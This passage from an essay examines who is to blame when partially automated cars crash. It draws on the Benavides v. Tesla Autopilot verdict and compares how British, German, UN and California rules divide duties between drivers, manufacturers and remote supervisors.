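McGee's history with the car matters more for judging Tesla. In the three months he had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On the final trip, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use. As at Williston, the software also let the driver use Autosteer on a kind of road the manual ruled out.

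By the direct test, this case is even clearer than Tempe. McGee was operating the accelerator, and the parties agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla therefore argued in *Benavides v. Tesla*, according to the trade site CarComplaints, that McGee's recklessness was the only cause and that car makers shouldn't have to insure the world against reckless drivers.

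Meaningful human control gives a less one-sided answer. The car detected the danger, but the driving system as a whole did not respond, so it failed the tracking condition. McGee knew he was responsible but seems to have misjudged what the car could do. He thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla knew what the automation could do and had 23 records of this driver misusing it. It could also have limited his access, which other customers could not have done.

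McGee's mistaken belief reduces his blame somewhat but doesn't remove it, so he still isn't a mere crumple zone. A driver doesn't need to understand automation to know not to search the floor for a phone at 62 miles an hour, and after 23 lockouts McGee could hardly have thought that he was meant to look away.

The best point in Tesla's favour is that the crash might have happened without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee wouldn't have reached for his phone in a car without it. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. If Autopilot made no difference, Tesla's choices may have been careless without contributing to this death. Judge Bloom replied that certainty wasn't needed at that stage, and that an act can be a legal cause of an injury without being the only or main cause. She thought a jury could reasonably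 find that the design had made McGee complacent.

She also rejected Tesla's claim that it had no duty to warn him because everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. In her view, the question was whether everyone knows the danger of *relying on Autopilot* to avoid a collision. This is close to the distinction between knowing that one is responsible and knowing what the car can do, and the tracing condition requires the same person to know both.

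In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims' side and was not a defendant.

The jurors evidently did not use the direct test, since that would have put all the fault on McGee. They blamed the driver more than the maker, as the experiments would suggest, but they did not clear the maker of blame, as Awad and colleagues feared juries might. The theory of meaningful human control does not yield the maker's share of 33 per cent, though, and another jury might have chosen 20 or 50.

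Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still listed the appeal as pending in August on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber also wants the verdict thrown out because it thinks courts shouldn't require makers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

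Another of Tesla's supporters, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), argues in its brief that punitive damages are wrong where a maker met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk and was less at fault than somebody else. It cites a Florida appeals court that refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, which concerned the fatal Delray Beach crash. Meeting an industry standard is some evidence of care. But if the whole industry relies on drivers for things they can't reliably do, every maker can meet the standard and still give its customers an unreasonable task.

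### Does blame have to add up?

Critics can fairly object that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, although the misallocation argument can make it sound that way. Two burglars who break into a house together are each fully to blame, and in the same way, blaming Tesla more doesn't have to mean blaming McGee less.

The argument holds because it makes two separate claims, that the driver gets too much blame and that the maker gets too little. The first is true if the driver lacked knowledge, capacity or opportunity, and the second if the maker's people had all three and nobody holds them to account. Often only one is true. In the Tempe case, assigning more blame to Uber's managers would not be a reason to reduce the operator's.

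Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided into shares that add up to 100 per cent, because victims should not receive more than their losses. The jury in Florida put the losses at $129 million, and Tesla's 33 per cent comes to $42.57 million, the sum of the two compensatory awards against it. The jury wasn't asked to decide whether McGee was twice as much to blame as Tesla, though a newspaper reader may easily take his "67 per cent" to mean that.

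This also limits what we can learn from a verdict. A court can move 10 per cent of the compensation from a driver to a maker without changing its view of how badly the driver behaved, even though the move changes who pays and may well change how the maker designs its next car.

### Compensation without blame

A more practical objection is that strict liability already covers these cases, because it makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody in the company was careless. If victims are compensated, perhaps it doesn't matter much whether people have confused direct and meaningful control.

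Santoni de Sio takes this option seriously in the white paper. Fault liability is fair to drivers and makers because only the careless pay, but it may leave victims with nothing when a car fails in a way that no reasonable person could have predicted. Strict liability compensates these victims but puts a heavy burden on makers and may discourage innovation. He also discusses a proposal to give automated cars a *digital peculium*, named after the limited fund that Roman masters gave slaves to do business with. An insurance scheme could fill the fund, which would pay for damage that nobody could trace to a human fault.

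Such a fund might be an excellent way to pay hospital bills, but, like any insurance payment, it wouldn't close a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio reports that the European Commission's expert group listed compensation last among its five recommendations on responsibility.

The objection is right about part of active responsibility. A company that has to pay for every crash has a financial motive to prevent crashes, whether or not anyone blames it. Larger payments strengthen that motive, but a maker that earns more from a feature than it pays out in damages may decide to change nothing.

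In the *Benavides* appeal, even Tesla's supporters distinguish having to pay from being blamed. The victims' side took the case to trial only on strict-liability claims. The Washington Legal Foundation stresses that strict liability "dispenses with fault altogether", and concludes that the jury's finding of liability can't justify punishing Tesla. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. To decide whether the evidence met that standard, the appeals court has to consider what people at Tesla knew and did, not just whether the car was defective.

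### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers deny that new technologies create a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to them. We hold people responsible in many ways, such as blaming them, asking for their reasons and trying to change how they behave, and Tigard thinks some of these could make sense for machines too. When a car keeps braking for shadows, for example, engineers can correct it much as a teacher corrects a pupil.

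Correcting a car may well prevent the next crash, but the car can't understand why the victim's parents are angry or regret what it did, as they could ask a person to do. Tigard's view is therefore most convincing for the forms of responsibility that aim at better behaviour, and least convincing for blame. It also carries a practical risk, because if people grow used to holding the car responsible, it becomes a moral crumple zone that takes the blame in its makers' place and can't object.

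Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), a paper on autonomous weapons. Engineers never build anything to be perfectly safe, and society decides how much risk to tolerate. If a bridge meets a sensible standard and collapses in a freak storm, nobody is to blame, but if it falls short of the standard, the builders or inspectors are. Simpson and Müller argue that the same applies to robots, so each failure is either a tolerable accident or somebody's fault. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp later gave much the same answer.

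This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every death must have a culprit, but the misallocation argument doesn't depend on that assumption. It is mainly about blame falling on the wrong people, which can happen even if other people deserve it. If Simpson and Müller are correct that we can usually find someone at fault further back, the direct test looks worse, because it leaves that person out.

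Their approach also depends on who sets the standard and what they assume. Suppose a regulator approves partial automation because it would be safe with a driver who is always alert. The car may meet this standard while real drivers, whose attention lapses, keep crashing. The maker can then say it followed the rules, the regulator can say drivers should have paid attention, and the crashes count either as tolerable accidents or as the drivers' fault. If the regulator knew how poorly people supervise automation, the fault lies at least partly in the choice of standard.

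## How the law divides duties between driver and maker

Legislators make a similar choice when they decide who counts as the driver while the automation drives. If the law names the person in the seat, that person may have to answer for a crash even if they could not have prevented it. Somebody else has to take on the duty if the law protects that person. Britain, Germany and California divide the duties differently, and the United Nations publishes technical rules that many countries use to approve cars.

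### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally with its own equipment in control and nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Partial automation can't pass because it needs a supervisor, so anyone using it is still a driver with the usual liability.

If a car passes, the government can authorise specific features for specific places and conditions. Some features need a person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge* while the feature is on. This person has direct control because they are "in position to exercise control" of the car, even though they aren't controlling it. They commit no offence through the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, a court can't convict them just because they could have reached the brake.

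The user-in-charge must still be awake, licensed and within the drink and drug limits, but doesn't have to watch the road, according to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. They may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs them, but not a mobile phone. Their immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or the position of a car they have parked and left, and they lose it if they tamper with the equipment to make a feature run where it shouldn't.

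They also lose it if they don't respond to a *transition demand*, which is a request to take control within a set period. The Act requires the government to make rules that, as far as is practicable, secure five things:

- Anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand.
- The period is long enough to prepare and take control.
- The car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime.
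- The car gives another signal when the period ends.
- The car copes safely if nobody takes over.

Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically a company, responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The Act requires this entity to be competent, reputable and financially sound. The government can license operators to detect and deal with problems on journeys without a user-in-charge. It can also suspend a car's authorisation without the company's agreement, and a single traffic offence by the car is enough to justify this.

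This comes close to meaningful human control, because the company that knows the automation best is also responsible for it and can't pass the job of supervising it to the customer. But the tracing condition requires a person who understands both the car and their own responsibility. The Act lets the government require a company to nominate an individual, who must consent, but that person is responsible only for the information the company provides.

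The immunity also gives the user-in-charge a small incentive to over-delegate when only a pedestrian is in danger. Suppose they look up and see a pedestrian whom the car seems to have missed. They commit no driving offence if they do nothing, but if they grab the wheel and a crash follows, the Act protects them only if the crash resulted from what the car had done and not also from their own careless driving. Someone about to hit a lorry will probably act despite that risk, to save themselves.

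### What is in force in Britain

As of December 2026, nobody in Britain has this immunity, because nobody is legally a user-in-charge yet. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in June 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to reach Parliament in 2027.

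The draft covers how well a car must drive but not how it returns control to a person. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) leaves this to other rules, so the UK still has no detailed standard for the handover, one of the hardest moments in automated driving.

A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The scheme allows trials without a driver, but Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator in London had completed the first stage by September. That month, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, began carrying paying passengers there under the older rules for private hire cars. London's first robotaxi service therefore relies on direct control, with a licensed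 driver who must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and accept legal responsibility for the whole journey.

Another British rule addresses over-delegation more directly. From 7 January 2027, regulations will reserve certain marketing terms for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Drivers may then be less likely to mistake partial automation for a car that needs no supervision.

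### Germany's driver who may look away

Germany has had rules for conditional automation since 21 June 2017, when two new sections of its Road Traffic Act took effect, according to a briefing by the Bundestag's research service. Under Section 1a, in the text published by Haufe, anyone who activates a conditionally automated driving function and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even while they aren't steering. The reinsurer Gen Re notes that this person also remains responsible.

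Under German law, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay receptive enough to take over immediately when the car requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the automation no longer apply. A driver who ignores a burst tyre may therefore be at fault even if the car never issued a request. The British immunity has no similar exception.

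A Bundestag paper explains that "immediately" means without culpable delay, which courts have to judge case by case. The car must give enough warning, but the statute doesn't specify how many seconds. *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), by Germany's consumer federation vzbv, criticised the draft law for not defining a "timely" request, among other objections.

The 2017 rules rely mainly on direct control but allow drivers to look away. They could encourage both under-delegation and over-delegation. A cautious driver who can't tell how quickly a court would expect them to react may leave the automation off, even where it drives more safely than they do. Another may think that being allowed to look away means they can stop paying attention altogether.

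### A supervisor outside the car

In 2021 Germany added rules for cars with no driver. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), was meant to bring such vehicles into regular operation, and it became law that July. The cars may run only in approved operating areas, and a car that can't continue safely has to bring itself to a safe stop.

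The law divides the duties between the manufacturer, the keeper (usually the owner) and a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The keeper has to make sure that somebody performs this role. A private owner would find the duties difficult to meet, so the rules suit companies with fleets better than families with one car.

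These are the German rules that come closest to meaningful human control, because they give an identifiable person both a duty and the power to stop the car. But that person may still lack the information to use the power well. The remote agent in Austin also had a clear role, but gave the wrong answer about a school bus. Requiring human approval for unusual manoeuvres may also lead to under-delegation if the car could have handled them safely by itself, as Waymo's backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut suggests.

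### The UN's technical rules

The United Nations rules concern what a car must do before a country approves it, not who is to blame after a crash. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers partial automation. It relies on direct control and leaves the driver responsible, but requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, to limit over-delegation.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without supervision. As the UK government describes it, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, with visual and audible warnings, and must stop safely if they don't. This is a step towards meaningful control because safety doesn't depend entirely on a driver who may not be ready. The ten-second minimum has become an informal international benchmark.

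A broader UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. In June 2026 the UK government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. It would require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers would have to support their safety claims with evidence. The draft sets no minimum time for a driver to take over, so each manufacturer would have to justify the time it chose. This could lead to longer warnings where people need them, if regulators are willing to reject times that are too short.

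### California's operator

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an automated car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the automation to engage. If the automation fails, the car must alert the operator, and it must be able to stop completely if they don't take over. The code doesn't specify how long the operator has to take over.

This definition relies on direct control when somebody is in the driver's seat. It works less well when nobody is, since the person who engages a driverless taxi might be a passenger pressing a start button. Legislators have since placed more of the burden on companies. Under a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, police have been able since July 2026 to send the manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The notice is not a fine, but it reaches people who can change the software,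 and it also goes to the state regulator, which can restrict the company's permit.

The main differences are as follows:

| Question | Britain, 2024 Act | Germany, 2017 | Germany, 2021 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the driver while the automation drives? | The user-in-charge, but with immunity for how the car drives | Whoever activated the automation | Nobody in the car | The person in the driver's seat, or whoever engaged the automation |
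| When must a person take over? | By the end of the transition period | On request or when the need is obvious | Never; the car stops itself | When the car alerts them to a failure |
| How long do they have? | Long enough to prepare; figure not yet set | Enough time; no figure | Not applicable | No figure |
| What must they be able to do? | Stay awake and fit to drive, and notice a demand | Stay receptive and take over without culpable delay | Approve manoeuvres and switch the car off remotely | Take control |
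| Who answers when nobody operates the car? | The authorised company and any licensed operator | Not covered | Keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer | Mainly the company |
| In use in December 2026? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A takeover two seconds late

Suppose a woman is reading on her car's built-in screen while the car drives itself along a motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. The car detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and gives her ten seconds to take over.

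| Time | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The screen goes off and the car requests a takeover | 0 metres |
| 10 seconds | The period ends and the car starts braking gently | 250 metres |
| 12 seconds | She takes the wheel, which cancels the braking | 296 metres |
| 14 seconds | She hits a slow maintenance lorry | 338 metres |

If the British Act were in force and the authorised period were ten seconds, her immunity would have ended four seconds before the crash. Prosecutors would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving. She could argue that the crash resulted from the car's failure to cope safely with her lack of response. If she produced enough evidence to raise this point, prosecutors would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the car was at fault, the regulator could fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation.

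If the car had hit the lorry after nine seconds, while still driving itself, she would have been immune even if she had never looked up.

In Germany, she would have been the driver for all 14 seconds. The court would have to decide whether taking 12 seconds was a culpable delay. It could consider how clear the warning was and what she could see when she looked up. The UN rule's ten-second minimum would be relevant evidence about the car but wouldn't give her immunity for the first ten seconds. A driver who took eight seconds might still be at fault if the danger was obvious after three.

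The lorry's crew could probably get compensation in either country. In Germany, according to the Bundestag's research service, the car's keeper is strictly liable while the driver is liable for fault, so the keeper may have to pay even if the driver did nothing wrong. In Britain, the car's insurance must cover both the human driver and the automation. If the car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, who may include the person in the driver's seat.

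The British rule is more predictable for the woman, while the German rule can take better account of what she was able to do. Neither rule establishes that ten seconds was enough for her, since some drivers need much longer to take over.

### The awkward middle

The British immunity does not protect someone who supervises partial automation. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman address this group in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). The "awkward middle" is the range between fully human and fully automated driving, in which a human and a computer share the work.

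Widen and Koopman propose that the law treat the automation as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable for breaches of this duty. A victim could then argue that the car drove negligently, without having to find a defect in its software. If the human supervisor was also negligent, a court could divide liability between the supervisor and the manufacturer.

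They base this division on what the car was doing and what it required of the person, not on SAE International's levels. A car that needs supervision should monitor whether the person is supervising it. When the automation asks someone to take over, that person should have at least ten seconds before responsibility can pass to them, and longer if the situation requires it.

The computer driver in this proposal is a legal device for holding the manufacturer liable. It resembles the rule that an employer pays for harm done by an employee, except that nobody has to believe the computer did anything morally wrong. The proposal is therefore consistent with the principle that software can't deserve blame.

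Under these rules, the family of the man killed at Williston could have argued that the computer driver breached its duty because a careful driver would have braked for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla could have replied that the man had ignored the road for long periods. The court would have had to weigh both failures instead of treating his access to the brake as decisive.

The proposal is closer to meaningful control than a rule that always blames the supervisor, and it gives manufacturers a reason to prevent over-delegation. But it deals mainly with liability after a crash. The ten seconds also don't help when a supervisor has to notice a danger that the automation has missed, because they start with a request and the automation doesn't make one.

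### The Delft recommendations

Preventing the next crash is the main concern of Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*. They report on a workshop at Delft with 11 experts from industry, government and research. The participants agreed that drivers often misunderstand their role in cars with partial or conditional automation, and that current driving tests don't prepare people for it. They proposed three main actions:

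- *Continuous driver assessment*, with regular checks or modular training that change as the cars change.
- *Ongoing safety certification* for cars, which would cover software updates as well as the original vehicle.
- *Learning communities*, in which regulators, manufacturers and researchers would share knowledge about particular uses, such as trucking or public transport.

The participants also wanted better fail-safes that keep a car safe when its technology or its driver fails. Calvert and Zgonnikov add that regulators can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately. A driver may be competent in one car but not in another that gives different warnings, and a car that is safe with a trained test driver may not be with its owner.

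The case for certifying updates is strong, since a manufacturer can change how thousands of cars behave overnight. The British Act already allows for requirements that a car must keep meeting after authorisation. Continuously assessing every driver is harder to justify, because regularly testing millions of people would be expensive and better knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more vigilant. A short test when an update changes what the driver has to do would be more proportionate. The UK government has asked whether users-in-charge should have special training and how often they should repeat it, but hasn't yet decided.

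Calvert and Zgonnikov overstate one difficulty when they say level 3 requires the driver to remain vigilant at all times. Neither SAE International nor German law requires this. Staying receptive to a request to take over is easier, though still hard for somebody absorbed in a film.

A useful distinction for legislators is between nominal liability and real responsibility. A statute that settles only nominal liability may leave the underlying problem unsolved. The German rules of 2017 run some risk of this because they make the driver responsible without specifying how quickly the driver must respond.

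### Whether the law needs bright lines

Lawyers may object that meaningful human control comes in degrees, while the law needs clear answers. A police officer has to know who the driver is, and a person reading in a moving car has to know when they must stop reading. Neither can first work out a score for tracking and tracing. Criminal law in particular should let people know in advance what could get them convicted.

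This is a good reason not to write "meaningful human control" into a traffic offence. But the law already relies on many standards that come in degrees. German courts decide whether a delay was culpable, and British courts ask what a careful and competent driver would have done. Regulators can make such standards more precise. For example, the UK government reports that when the Dutch vehicle authority assesses automated lane keeping, it takes careful and competent driving to mean the skill of someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner.

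A graded notion can also help legislators decide where to draw a bright line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests on ordinary drivers found that 90 per cent could take over safely within 10 seconds and 99 per cent within 20. A 10-second limit would make one driver in ten responsible for a takeover they couldn't complete safely in time, while a 20-second limit would do this to only one in a hundred. Under either limit, the driver would still have a definite number of seconds to respond, and the manufacturer would have to build a car that could drive itself safely for that long.

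Any such cutoff will be unfair to some people. A person who needs 21 seconds is hardly more blameworthy than one who needs 19, and a longer period doesn't help if the car's sensors can't detect hazards far enough ahead to provide it. Courts can correct some of this by considering what the person was able to do, as German courts may, but this reduces the certainty that the cutoff was meant to provide.
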